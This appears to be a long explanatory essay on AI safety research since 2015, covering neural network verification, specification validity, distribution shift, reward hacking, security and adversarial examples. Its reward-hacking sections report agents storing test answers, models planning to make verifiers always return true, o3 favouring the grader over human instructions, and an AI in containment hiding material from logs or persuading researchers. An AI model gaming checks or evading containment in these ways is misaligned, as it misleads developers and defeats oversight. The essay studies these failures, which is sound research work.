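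The quickest method, interval arithmetic, tracks the smallest and largest possible values through the network. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.2. The second neuron's output has the same range, so the upper limit on their sum is 0.4. This is too high to prove the requirement, even though it is true. The two neurons can never be active together, because x₁ − x₂ and x₂ − x₁ can't both be positive, but interval arithmetic bounds each neuron separately and ignores this connection. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, attributes failures of this type to "severe overapproximations".

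One remedy is to split the problem into cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second neuron gives zero and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 0.2. If x₂ is larger, the same argument applies with the inputs swapped. So the true maximum is 0.2, reached when one input is 0.1 and the other is −0.1. But every neuron that could be either active or inactive doubles the number of cases. With 300 such neurons there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

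A better method bounds each ReLU from above with a straight line. For any z between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is at most z/2 + 0.1. If z is x₁ − x₂, the first neuron outputs at most z/2 + 0.1 and the second at most −z/2 + 0.1. The z terms cancel when these are added, which gives an upper bound of exactly 0.2 without splitting any neurons. On larger networks the lines leave some slack, which accumulates from layer to layer, so the leading tools calculate linear bounds first and split neurons only where the bounds are too loose.

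### From twenty neurons to millions of parameters

There was very little work of this kind for the 2015 document to cite. Its main example was a 2010 paper by Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella, whose method handled networks with a single hidden layer of no more than about 20 neurons. The breakthrough was Reluplex, published in 2017 by Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues. They adapted a standard procedure for solving linear inequalities so that it splits a ReLU into two cases only when simpler corrections fail. They tried it on 45 networks from ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters. Proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

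Verifying the same networks is now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the required property in 139 cases and found an input that violates it in the other 47. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, or 94 per cent. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

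The range of network sizes makes the field look more capable than it is, because difficulty also depends on the type of network and the size of the input region. The problems for the 138-million-parameter network, an image classifier, include some in which only one pixel may vary. Another set of problems uses two vision transformers, built on the design behind today's language models, with about 70,000 parameters each. Their designers removed layers to make verification feasible, and the networks classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. The participants also voted on which sets of problems to include, so 94 per cent is not an estimate of how many real networks they could verify.

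Accuracy suffers even when engineers train a network to be easy to verify. In one set of problems, the networks had to keep the same answer when every pixel of a small photograph changed by up to 2/255 of its range, which a person would barely notice. The most provable network was right on 83.5 per cent of the test photographs, but α,β-CROWN could prove that it was both right and stable on only 66 per cent. For changes of up to 8/255, those figures fell to 57 and 35 per cent. Ladner and colleagues included some problems from this set that α,β-CROWN had earlier failed to solve in 1,000 seconds, and the tool solved 63 per cent of the set in the competition.

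The verifiers are programs too, and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support one with a valid counterexample. Most of the methods also assume exact arithmetic, but a real network rounds its results, and different software rounds them differently. Ladner and colleagues had to choose one version of the software that runs the networks as the reference for borderline cases. The survey's list of hazardous bugs had already included this type of portability problem.

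A larger difficulty is that the theorems cover narrow cases. Most of the image problems concern small changes to particular photographs, and a proof for one photograph doesn't cover the next. In one set of problems, which also covers medical questions, researchers try to deal with meaning by proving that a classifier recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each question into a list of 30 numbers. The researchers rephrase the question in many ways, draw the smallest box around the resulting points, and check whether a second, tiny network of about 4,000 parameters gives the right answer everywhere in the box. The two best tools solved all 1,080 problems in this set and found errors in 662 of the boxes. But an error may lie at a point that matches no actual sentence, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside every box. The proofs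 also don't cover the language model that produces the numbers.

Networks that control machines pose a further problem because each output affects the next input. In their report on a sister competition to VNN-COMP, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) cite this feedback as the difference between its "closed-loop" problems and VNN-COMP's. The competing tools must track both the network and a mathematical model of the machine over time. The result bears more directly on whether the machine will behave safely, but it depends on the model of the machine as well as on the network.

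### Why a system can't vouch for its equals

For the long term, Russell and colleagues added an obstacle that faster computers can't remove. An AI system might rewrite itself many times, and they warned that, for reasons of mathematical logic, a sufficiently powerful formal system can't gain assurance about similar systems "in the obvious way".

Imagine an AI system that acts only on what it can prove in a formal system T, and that is designing a successor to work the same way. It would like to know that the successor's proofs can be trusted, which means proving, for every statement s:

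if T proves s, then s is true

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system like T can prove "if T proves s, then s is true" for a given s only if it can already prove s. If T could prove this for "0 = 1", it could also prove "0 = 1" itself and would be inconsistent. It follows that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency, which is Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. T may be able to vouch for a weaker system, but then each generation of successors would have to be weaker than the last.

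The obstacle rules out only blanket trust in a successor. The original system can still check every proof that its successor presents, or prove a particular property of a particular program. Engineers already do this. Klein and colleagues never proved that the logic behind seL4 is consistent, and relied on a small, simple program being able to check the finished proof. A more immediate problem for today's AI systems is that their successors are trained networks, and nobody can state in a formal language what those networks should do.

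### Guaranteed safe AI

Russell and Tegmark returned to the 2015 goal in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), written with David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and 12 others, including Barrett, one of the inventors of Reluplex. They argue that advanced AI should meet standards at least as strict as those for other safety-critical systems. Above certain thresholds of risk or capability, developers would have to show that their systems are safe.

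The proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the model. These are essentially φ, ψ and the proof that connects them. The guarantee may be only a limit on the probability of harm.

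With this approach, engineers can work around the opacity of large networks by proving something about what a network produces instead of about the network itself. A powerful but untrusted AI system could propose a control program for a power station, together with a proof that the program keeps the temperature within limits. A simple checker could reject any program without a valid proof. Like the HACMS monitor, the checker wouldn't depend on how the network arrived at its proposal.

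Critics have focused on the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has models of biology or human society accurate enough to support strong guarantees about the physical world. Even a good model would need unobtainable measurements of the starting conditions. Defenders can reply that a model may be made cautious by covering a wide range of possibilities, and that the first applications would be narrow.

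HACMS lends some support to both sides. Its proofs withstood expert attackers, but they concerned messages, memory and boundaries on a map, and did not cover faulty hardware or physical tampering. The power station is similar because engineers have good models of heat and pressure. But for an AI system that gives medical advice to millions of people, a cautious model might have to allow for so many outcomes that no useful action would pass verification.

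### When proofs become cheap

In 2015 the shortage of people who could write proofs was a barrier to verification. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 experts in formal methods. AI systems that write proofs are now removing this barrier, and nobody has to trust these systems because reliable proof checkers can check their work.

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025), including Tegmark, reported one of the first large measurements of how well language models write verified programs. They gave models more than 12,000 formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs that the code met the specifications. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, which finds much of the proof automatically, and on 27 per cent in Lean, where the programmer must usually supply more of it. Those figures are already out of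 date, as AI systems were writing Lean proofs of research-level mathematical theorems by late 2026.

Developers are also using AI to build verification tools. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak spent two months working with the coding agent Claude Code to build Vibecheck, which proves properties of neural networks and was the runner-up at VNN-COMP 2026. Ladner and colleagues recorded 3,108 solved problems for it, only 56 fewer than the winner, and no wrong answers. That is impressive, but it is evidence from testing, and nobody has proved that Vibecheck itself is correct.

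The effect of easier proofs will depend on which part of verification took the most work. For seL4 it was clearly the proof. Klein and colleagues spent about four person-months writing the specification and 20 person-years on the proof, 60 times as much. If AI can do most of that work, more kernels, compilers and cryptographic libraries could have proofs, and the concern about cost raised in the survey would matter much less for this kind of software. Re-proving a program after each change would also become practical.

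For a system that learns to act in the world, φ and ψ were the main difficulty from the start. Even with a faster prover, engineers still have to define a pedestrian and show that the roads match the model. But faster proofs can help them find mistakes in their specifications. The first stage of the seL4 proof led to about 300 changes in the specification, some to make the proof easier and others to correct errors in the design. If a proof attempt takes an hour instead of a year, engineers can try many versions of a requirement and see what each one implies.

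Making proofs easier to produce also makes a careless specification more dangerous. Suppose someone asks for a sorting program and requires only that its output be in ascending order. A human programmer will still write a program that returns the input numbers, but an AI system that searches for the easiest program to prove correct could write one that always returns an empty list, and the checker would accept the proof.

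## Validity: when a correct system still does the wrong thing

A sorting program that always returns an empty list can be proved correct if the requirement says only that the output must be in order. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* covers faulty requirements like this one under validity, along with failures that occur because an environmental assumption φ is false. It also includes a mixed case, in which satisfying the requirement ψ does harm only because φ is false.

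### One robot, three failures

Suppose engineers build a robot vacuum cleaner and require it to clear the floor of dirt by five o'clock, assuming that its battery lasts an hour. If an old battery dies after six minutes and half the dirt is still there at five, the robot has violated its requirement because the assumption was false.

The engineers also assume that any small loose object on the floor is dirt. The owner drops an earring, and the robot picks it up as dirt. The floor is clean, so the robot has satisfied ψ. The owner objects only because the assumption was false, which makes this an example of the document's mixed case.

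Russell and colleagues take an example of a requirement that is itself wrong from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Engineers tell a robot to clean up as much dirt as possible and give it an action that empties its container. The robot then repeatedly dumps its dirt on the floor and collects it again.

Some of these failures are easier to detect than others. A monitor that checks ψ at five o'clock would report the dead battery, but it would report success for the swallowed earring and the endless dumping. People would discover those two only by looking at something that ψ leaves out.

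### The vacuum cleaner in numbers

In this example, the room contains 10 units of dirt. The robot collects one unit a minute, needs one minute to dump everything it holds, and runs for an hour. It can clean the room once and stop, or clean, dump and start again. The table compares the two plans under two rewards.

| | Clean once and stop | Clean, dump and repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Dirt collected in the hour | 10 | 55 |
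| Dirt on the floor at the end | 0 | 5 |
| Reward of 1 for each unit collected | 10 | 55 |
| Penalty of 1 per minute for each unit on the floor | −45 | −310 |

A robot rewarded for dirt collected earns more than five times as much if it dumps the dirt and collects it again, and it leaves the floor half as dirty as it was at the start. Making later rewards count for less doesn't help, because the robot starts dumping only once the floor is clean, so any reward from dumping is extra. A fine for each dump works only if it is large enough. Each full cycle earns 10 points, so a fine of 9 still leaves a net gain, and a dirtier room would need a larger fine. With a penalty for dirt on the floor, which is close to what Russell and colleagues recommend, the robot does best by cleaning once and stopping.

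A simple balance shows where the mistake lies:

dirt at the end = dirt at the start + dirt that arrives − dirt collected + dirt dumped

If the robot can't dump anything or affect how much dirt arrives, collecting as much dirt as possible is the same as leaving as little as possible. The requirement would have been a good one for such a robot, and whoever wrote it may have had one in mind. So even the document's example of a plainly wrong requirement is close to the mixed case.

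The better requirement also depends on assumptions. The robot needs a way to measure dirt on the floor. If it uses a camera, it can improve its score by sweeping dust under the rug. It could also block the door so that less dirt comes in.

### Can anyone check a specification?

Russell and colleagues accept that a specification ψ can't be verified, because nobody has written a formal statement of what people want. If someone wrote such a statement, D′, a computer could check whether ψ implies D′, but the original question would remain, because D′ itself might not capture what people want.

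They conclude only that one cannot "straightforwardly" prove that a specification is good, so partial checks are still possible, and D′ can serve as one. For the vacuum cleaner, a second engineer might write that no action may leave the floor dirtier than before. The robot that maximises dirt collected breaks this rule the first time it dumps dirt back on the floor, so an attempt at a proof would expose the conflict. If one requirement in ten had a serious error, and an independent second description revealed 80 per cent of those errors, only one requirement in fifty would still be wrong. But an engineer who writes both descriptions will probably overlook the same thing in both.

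People could also read the requirement and judge whether it is what they want. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well this works with 62 adults and a simple game of capture the flag. Each participant saw 30 cases from a set of 60. Each case consisted of a starting position and a formal specification that limited the blue team's moves. The participant had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some of those plans would lose, or no plan could meet it.

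The participants were right 45 per cent of the time. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so a person who approved every one would have scored about 50 per cent. When a specification allowed the blue team to lose, the participants were wrong more often than right. Translating the formulas into indented English or decision trees made no measurable difference. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better. Participants were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

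Only 13 of the 62 rated themselves as familiar with formal methods, so a team of specialists might do better. The tendency to approve is more worrying than the average score, because such a review is meant to catch bad specifications. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed formal specifications were easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested the claim on people.

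*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* proposes both inspection and simulation for checking the ethical principles of a future AI system. Simulation has the advantage that watching a system act is easier than reading a formula. An owner who saw the vacuum cleaner empty itself onto the carpet would object at once. But the survey notes that simulation may fall short, because values such as courage and love are complicated features of the world that a simulation could easily leave out, and because a superintelligent system would have actions and plans that the systems used for testing lacked. The vacuum cleaner has the same problem on a small scale, since a simulated robot that never happened to try dumping would appear to behave well. The survey suggests much richer simulations, but notes that it might then be possible to harm the simulated beings.

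A third option is to learn from people's judgements what they want and score the system's behaviour with the result. But the learned scorer can have errors that no written requirement covers. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a reward model, which scores another model's outputs, that OpenAI created to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. It happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it learned to mention them, and OpenAI used some of their outputs to train further models, which spread the behaviour. A review of written requirements could not have found this error, because none of them mentioned goblins. People noticed it because goblins are conspicuous, but they would have much more trouble catching a scorer that gave slightly higher scores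 to a confident tone.

### False assumptions: distribution shift

A trained model rarely comes with written assumptions about its environment (φ), but anyone who relies on its test results assumes that the cases in use will resemble those in the test. This assumption is false under distribution shift, and several of the institute's 2015 grants funded methods for handling such shifts.

Robot arms are useful for studying robustness because researchers can change one condition at a time. LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a can of soup in a basket. Systems called policies attempt these tasks by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Some policies now succeed almost every time. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 policies under 22 changes made before the robot starts, such as a different camera position, and 20 made while it is working,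 such as moving the target. The researchers reviewed the altered tasks six times to make sure that each could still be done, so the requirement stayed the same and only the conditions changed.

Under normal conditions the policies succeeded on 64 to 98.5 per cent of attempts. Changes made before the task lowered their success rate by 32 percentage points on average, and changes made during it lowered the rate by 26.5. In some failures, high-performing policies still made the grasping motion after the researchers had removed the object, and moved almost as before when the researchers replaced the instruction with meaningless tokens. This looks like memorisation, although *LIBERO-Pro2.0* warns that such observations don't prove it.

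Good results under normal conditions did not reliably predict good results under changed ones. The policy FastWAM beat π0.5 by 97.8 per cent to 93.3 on ordinary tasks, but lost by 70.1 to 73.8 when conditions changed during the task. Two policies designed for robustness fell by 33 and 35 points when conditions changed before the task began, slightly more than the average. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) reports a similar pattern for six models. Their average success fell to about 58 per cent when the camera moved and 60 per cent when the robot changed, while different lighting did little harm. Moving the camera probably lowers success because it changes how an object's position in the image relates to where the arm has to go.

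Policies can respond very differently to the same change, which makes φ awkward for an engineer to write down. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, one change to how the robot executes its task cut the success rate of 15 of the 17 policies to 5 per cent or less, while the other two still succeeded 72 and 87 per cent of the time. An assumption that is essential for one system may therefore matter little for another with nearly the same score on the ordinary test. Engineers can measure this only for changes that somebody has thought of.

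### Wrong requirements: reward hacking

Exploiting a wrong requirement later became known as *reward hacking* or *specification gaming*. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) defines reward hacking as using shortcuts that satisfy a task's formal requirements but violate its intended objective, which is very close to the 2015 wording. Google Brain and OpenAI researchers had already made it a separate research topic in 2016. Rogero recounts an early case in which trainers rewarded a simulated claw when a human observer thought it had grasped a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the observer's camera.

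Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026), in *BAITBENCH*, measured how often AI agents take such a shortcut when an honest solution is also available. They asked seven agents to build prediction programs and improve their score on a public test. In one task, each record belonged to a source such as a customer, and the program had to predict a number y:

y = β·x + b + noise

The term β·x can be learned from the customer's recorded features x. The offset b differs for each customer and is unrelated to the features. Suppose β·x is 3 and b is 2. A program that uses only the features predicts 3. But the same customers appear in the training data and the public test, so a program can look up this customer's earlier figures and predict 5. This raises the public score but doesn't help with new customers, whom the researchers kept for a hidden test.

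Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two of the seven models in the experiment, also judged the runs. On average they classed 57.1 per cent as reward hacking, close to the 59.5 per cent that a judge from outside the seven found. The rate was 82.5 per cent on the customer task but 16.3 per cent on a task with random labels, where an honest agent had to report that there was nothing to learn. Rates for individual agents ranged from 20.8 per cent for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. In most of the runs that both judges classed as hacking, the agent had named the shortcut or questioned its own method.

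In half of the runs, Prasad and colleagues added a rule against such shortcuts, but the rate fell by only 6.2 points, to 54 per cent. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.4, whose rate dropped from 62 to 38 per cent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro got worse. Agents told only to raise the score did what they were told, so the requirement was at fault, as with the vacuum cleaner. Agents that used the shortcut despite the rule, however, broke a stated requirement, and rewriting the specification can't fix that. If the rule counts as part of ψ, their failure isn't one of validity in the 2015 sense, because the system did not meet its requirements.

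These rates are weak evidence of how often agents behave this way in ordinary work, because the researchers designed three artificial tasks to be tempting. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found much lower rates with different tasks and mostly older models, from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

AI systems that write code often have to pass software tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 projects, from a small data-format reader to an operating-system kernel. Each project had a written description and visible tests, which the agent could run and which checked features one at a time. Hidden tests then checked whether the features worked together, as the description required. The researchers subtracted the pass rate on the hidden tests from the pass rate on the visible ones.

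Every model scored almost perfectly on the visible tests, but the gap between visible and hidden test scores grew with the size of the project. The worst tenth of results got worse by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests. This is the same failure as the empty-list program on a larger scale, and running tests the agent had not seen was enough to expose it.

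Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad if the term implies a deliberate exploit. Some agents wrote each feature without cheating but failed to connect the pieces. Weaker models also had larger gaps, which suggests that lack of skill explains part of the result. The 2015 definition of validity avoids this dispute because it covers any system that meets its formal requirements but does something people don't want, whatever the reason. A developer who sees every test pass has the same problem whether the agent stored the answers or left the features unconnected.

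Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what AI systems can do. In June 2026 the research group METR estimated the length of tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could handle, measured by the time a person would need to do them. According to a July 2026 report by the technology site eWEEK, the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

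Distribution shift and reward hacking can be hard to tell apart. Rogero classifies a 2018 result by John Zech and colleagues as reward hacking. Their model learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital had taken an X-ray. This worked on the training data because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, but the model did much worse on unfamiliar scans. One could equally call this a distribution shift, since the model would have kept its accuracy if the hospitals had stayed the same. In the 2015 paper's terms, this is another case where the classification depends on what the engineers wrote down. The requirement ψ is too narrow if it asks for accuracy at these hospitals, but if it asks for accuracy everywhere, the problem is that the assumption φ is false.

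### The missing passage on machine learning

The 2015 document's short-term section on validity doesn't cover distribution shift in trained models, though its authors may once have planned to include it. The long-term section refers back to a short-term passage on guarantees for machine learning that doesn't exist. This faulty reference is already in the text of 23 January 2015, so the magazine's editing didn't cause it.

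In the survey, the missing passage is about the generalisation of concepts instead. The next sentence accordingly recommends directions for "concept learning research", where the January text has "machine learning research". Someone evidently adjusted both sentences with a particular topic in mind. This strengthens the case that a passage was cut from an early draft, and suggests that it dealt with how learned concepts carry over to new situations.

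The survey may preserve the older wording. It has "could be improve our abilities" where the January text has "could improve our abilities", and an editor is more likely to have corrected this slip than a copyist is to have introduced it. The survey also warns of "the collapse of shaky foundations" in AI theory, where the January text has only a mild remark about making systems more predictable. The authors may have toned the document down for a wider audience and, in the same revision, replaced the subject of concepts with the broader one of machine learning.

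Or the authors might have moved the January text's passage on learning algorithms from validity to verification and forgotten to change the reference. All of this is inferred from the wording. In the published text, a researcher who read only the short-term list would have found no entry under validity for a problem that soon became central to machine learning.

### Concepts in new contexts

The long-term section retains a request for research on how learned representations of "high-level human concepts" generalise, or fail to, in "radically new contexts". A system might learn what people mean by "injury" from medical records and then have to apply the concept to a technology that none of those records mention. Russell and colleagues hoped that if a system could learn some concepts reliably, engineers could use them to define its tasks and constraints. Engineers could then require the system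 to avoid whatever its learned concept of injury covers, instead of defining injury formally, but any errors in the concept would carry over into the requirement.

The survey describes a more extreme version of this problem, which it calls an ontological crisis. Suppose people tell an AI system to maximise the number of humans whose souls go to heaven. It starts by encouraging compassion and church attendance. Later it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and concludes that there are no souls. Its goal now refers to nothing, and more data about souls will not help. The survey asks whether a goal such as making human life meaningful could fail in the same way. This goes beyond distribution shift as researchers usually study it, where the goal still refers to something real, such as a soup can that somebody has moved during a robot test.

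### Manipulating the reward

The long-term section also predicts that "sophisticated agents" will try to manipulate or directly control their reward signals once systems become very capable and general. Milder forms of this behavior have appeared earlier than the prediction suggests. Rogero quotes the written reasoning of OpenAI models in training, one of which planned to "circumvent verify to always return true". It planned to disable the check instead of solving the task, like a warehouse robot that writes to its own parcel counter.

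A model can disable a check because that is the easiest way to finish. It would be more serious if training taught models to treat satisfying the grader as a goal in itself. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, tested for this in o3 in 2026. According to Rogero, they trained copies of the model to hold particular beliefs about what users, developers and the grading program preferred, and observed what the copies did when human instructions and the grader conflicted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. The experiment covered only one model, with artificially implanted beliefs, but it supports the 2015 prediction more directly than a count of exploited tests does.

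The evidence on whether greater capability makes the problem worse is mixed. Rogero cites a report by the software company Cursor in which more capable models generally hacked more, except for OpenAI's GPT models, while *SpecBench* suggests the opposite. More capable models make fewer honest mistakes but can also find more exploits, so the result probably depends on which of these a test mostly measures.

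### Learning values from behaviour

For the short term, Russell and colleagues expected people to write rules of good behaviour, for example for a self-driving car in an emergency. They cite Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's point that an ethical theory is of little use if a machine can't apply it fast enough, so engineers may need approximations that take less computation. Russell and colleagues doubted that written rules would work at all for systems that act powerfully across many domains. Even translating the law literally into a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, was far beyond anyone's ability. It would also be unsatisfactory, since legislators expect people to interpret the law flexibly. The December version adds that those people presumably already have background values that machines may lack.

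The alternative is for the system to learn values while it operates. The document's main example is inverse reinforcement learning, which starts with someone's behaviour and looks for the reward R that would explain it. In one common form,

P(R | behaviour) is proportional to P(behaviour | R) · P(R)

Suppose a system watches the vacuum cleaner's owner sweep the floor by hand. At first it treats two goals as equally likely, collecting as much dirt as possible and having a clean floor. She would tip out the dustpan and start again nine times out of ten if she wanted to collect dirt, but only once in a hundred times if she wanted a clean floor. When she finishes sweeping and stops, the probability that she wants a clean floor rises to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.10), or 91 per cent. After she does the same on a second occasion, it is 99 per cent. The system has avoided the textbook mistake even though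 nobody wrote a correct requirement.

The calculation relies on a short list of possible rewards and on a model of how people act. If the owner wanted to collect dirt but stopped because she was tired, the system would very confidently draw the wrong conclusion. A longer list makes the conclusion ambiguous, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because no action is then better than another. The document mentions that other methods could use different assumptions about how the person thinks. Later work on *cooperative* inverse reinforcement learning let the person teach the system deliberately.

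The survey lists further drawbacks of learning ethics from people. The result may be hard to inspect, and the system may misread the context or fit its examples too closely. Learned values can also fail under distribution shift. If the police ask the owner not to touch anything after a burglary, a system that has watched her only on ordinary days has no evidence about what she would want done with the floor.

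## Security: attacks on software and attacks on learned models

An assumption about the world can be false by accident, as when engineers expect a robot vacuum cleaner to encounter only dirt and its owner drops an earring. Someone can also make it false on purpose. *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* puts deliberate cases under security, which it defines as preventing "intentional manipulation by unauthorized parties". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote three paragraphs on short-term security research and two on long-term research, mostly about attacks on ordinary software.

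### Bugs, intruders and trust

Russell and colleagues expected AI systems to make up a growing share of what hackers can attack, because people would give them more critical jobs. They began with two bugs that had made headlines in 2014. Heartbleed was a mistake in OpenSSL, a library that many websites used to encrypt their traffic. The software did not check the message length a visitor gave, so it could send back whatever lay next to the message in memory, including passwords. The Bash bug, in a program many computers use to run commands, allowed text from outsiders to run as commands. Both bugs were in ordinary software, but an AI system on an affected server would have been as exposed as everything else there.

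As a remedy, the document cites SAFE, a DARPA programme to design hardware and software together so that such mistakes do no harm. The hardware labels each piece of data and checks a set of rules before every operation. For example, a rule might let a program read only the block of memory assigned to it. This rule would have stopped Heartbleed at the first byte past the end of the message. Russell and colleagues did not expect SAFE to remove every flaw, because a proof holds only if its assumptions are true. They suggested using SAFE first where safety justifies the cost.

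"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" also describes machine learning as a tool for defenders. A program can learn what normal network traffic looks like and report anything unusual, sort harmful software from harmless, or search code for errors an attacker could exploit.

Their last short-term topic was trust between AI systems that exchange information. Suppose cars warn one another about ice. In a simple reputation model, a car that has sent s true warnings and f false ones gets a trust score of

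(s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

A new car starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.9 after eight true warnings. The model works well against faulty sensors, which can fail at any time, but less well against someone who sends eight true warnings so that a false ninth will be believed.

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* summarizes security in its table of contents with the question "How can I prevent unauthorized access?", a slogan that the priorities document lacks. The question fits Heartbleed but is narrower than the definition of security, since people can manipulate a system using only access they are entitled to. For example, the sender of the false ice warning is using the network as its designers intended.

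### Defending against the system itself

Russell and colleagues did not know whether progress in AI would make security easier or harder in the long term. Systems would become more complex and AI-based attacks might be very effective, but better tools and more reliable software might also make well-defended systems much safer. They thought cryptography seemed to favour defenders. They gave no reason, but the usual one is that a key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries them all but adds almost no work for the defender. The argument assumes that no shortcut exists, which nobody has proved for the ciphers in everyday use.

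The 2015 research priorities also suggest a long-term defence against attacks from "within", which is to run an AI system in a secure container in case its goals turn out to be wrong. The survey covers this over several pages, including whether a system could hide material from its own logs and how to train researchers to resist its attempts at persuasion. It suggests borrowing from the control of nuclear weapons, for example by requiring two people to authorise critical decisions. It also proposes tripwires, alarms that respond to signs of a breakout such as unexpected use of memory, bandwidth or communication channels.

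One of the survey's requirements is that AI builders should want to use the container, so it should run the same experiments as an open system without much loss of speed and offer familiar tools. This is sensible, because a team in a hurry will leave out a secure container that slows research. The survey also acknowledges that a system with bad goals might behave well until people let it out, so being able to read its beliefs and goals could matter more than the container.

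### The attack that nobody listed

The word "adversarial" does not appear in the January or December version of the priorities document, or in the survey. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a trained model get it wrong. If a vandal alters a road sign so that a self-driving car misreads it, this is intentional manipulation by an unauthorised party, so it belongs under security by the 2015 definition. But the vandal never touches the car's computer, and a machine built like SAFE would carry out the mistaken classification because every step follows its rules.

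*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had already shown that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. Ilya Sutskever, a co-author, later signed the institute's open letter. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation a few weeks before the Puerto Rico conference. The magazine version of the priorities document, published a year later on 31 December 2015, still did not cover the subject.

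Attacks on simpler classifiers were older still. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to an email could get it past a spam filter while leaving it readable. By 2006 others had classified attacks by whether they take place during training (*poisoning*) or afterwards (*evasion*), and in 2007 a major machine learning conference held a workshop on the subject. Meanwhile, when filters began to analyse the text of emails, spammers put the text into images, and when filters began to analyse the images, spammers added visual noise.

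This history matters for the advice to use machine learning against intruders and malware, because a malware detector, unlike a program that sorts photographs of cats, faces opponents who can study it and adapt. Biggio and Roli warn that machine learning can become the weakest link in a system's security. They also point out that the more accurate of two classifiers may be easier to fool, so a buyer who compares only ordinary test scores could choose the less secure one.

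The survey cites Szegedy and colleagues in its only mention of "deep learning". It asks how the "discontinuity/instability" they found might affect reinforcement learning agents, and proposes that an agent should need at least two distinct perspectives on a situation before classifying it. So someone at the institute knew the result and saw that it mattered. But the entry is under long-term control, in a list of questions about particular designs, and does not mention attackers.

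Using a second perspective was a reasonable idea, but the paper cited for it gives mixed evidence. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples for one small network and tested them on a slightly different one, which misclassified between 7 and 20 per cent of them, depending on which network the examples were made for. Between some pairs of simpler models, the figure was over 70 per cent. A second model would therefore have caught many of these attacks, but how many depends on how similar the two models are, and an attacker who knows about both can target both.

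Russell and colleagues said their examples were not exhaustive, and the institute's 2015 grants included a project on attacks against learning systems. Still, their omission of such attacks shows that in early 2015 they pictured software as the attacker's target, with the learned model either running on it or helping to defend it.

### How small changes add up

Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network misclassify it. On handwritten digits, with each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51 per cent. They did the same to the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, which labelled a series of pictures as ostriches after changes that a person could barely see.

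Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose a positive score means that the model sees a pedestrian. Now raise every input that has a positive weight by a small amount ε, and lower every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each of the n terms then pushes the score up. If the weights have an average size of m, the score rises by

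ε · m · n

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or 150,528 inputs. Let the average weight be 0.01 and let each input change by 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record. The score then shifts by

(1/255) · 0.01 · 150,528 ≈ 5.9

If the model converts its score into a probability with the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), a score of −2 means a 12 per cent chance of a pedestrian. After the change the score is 3.9 and the probability is 98 per cent, although the photograph looks the same. The score can move this far because the photograph has so many inputs. In an image with only 784 inputs, the size of the handwritten digits, the same step would shift the score by 0.03.

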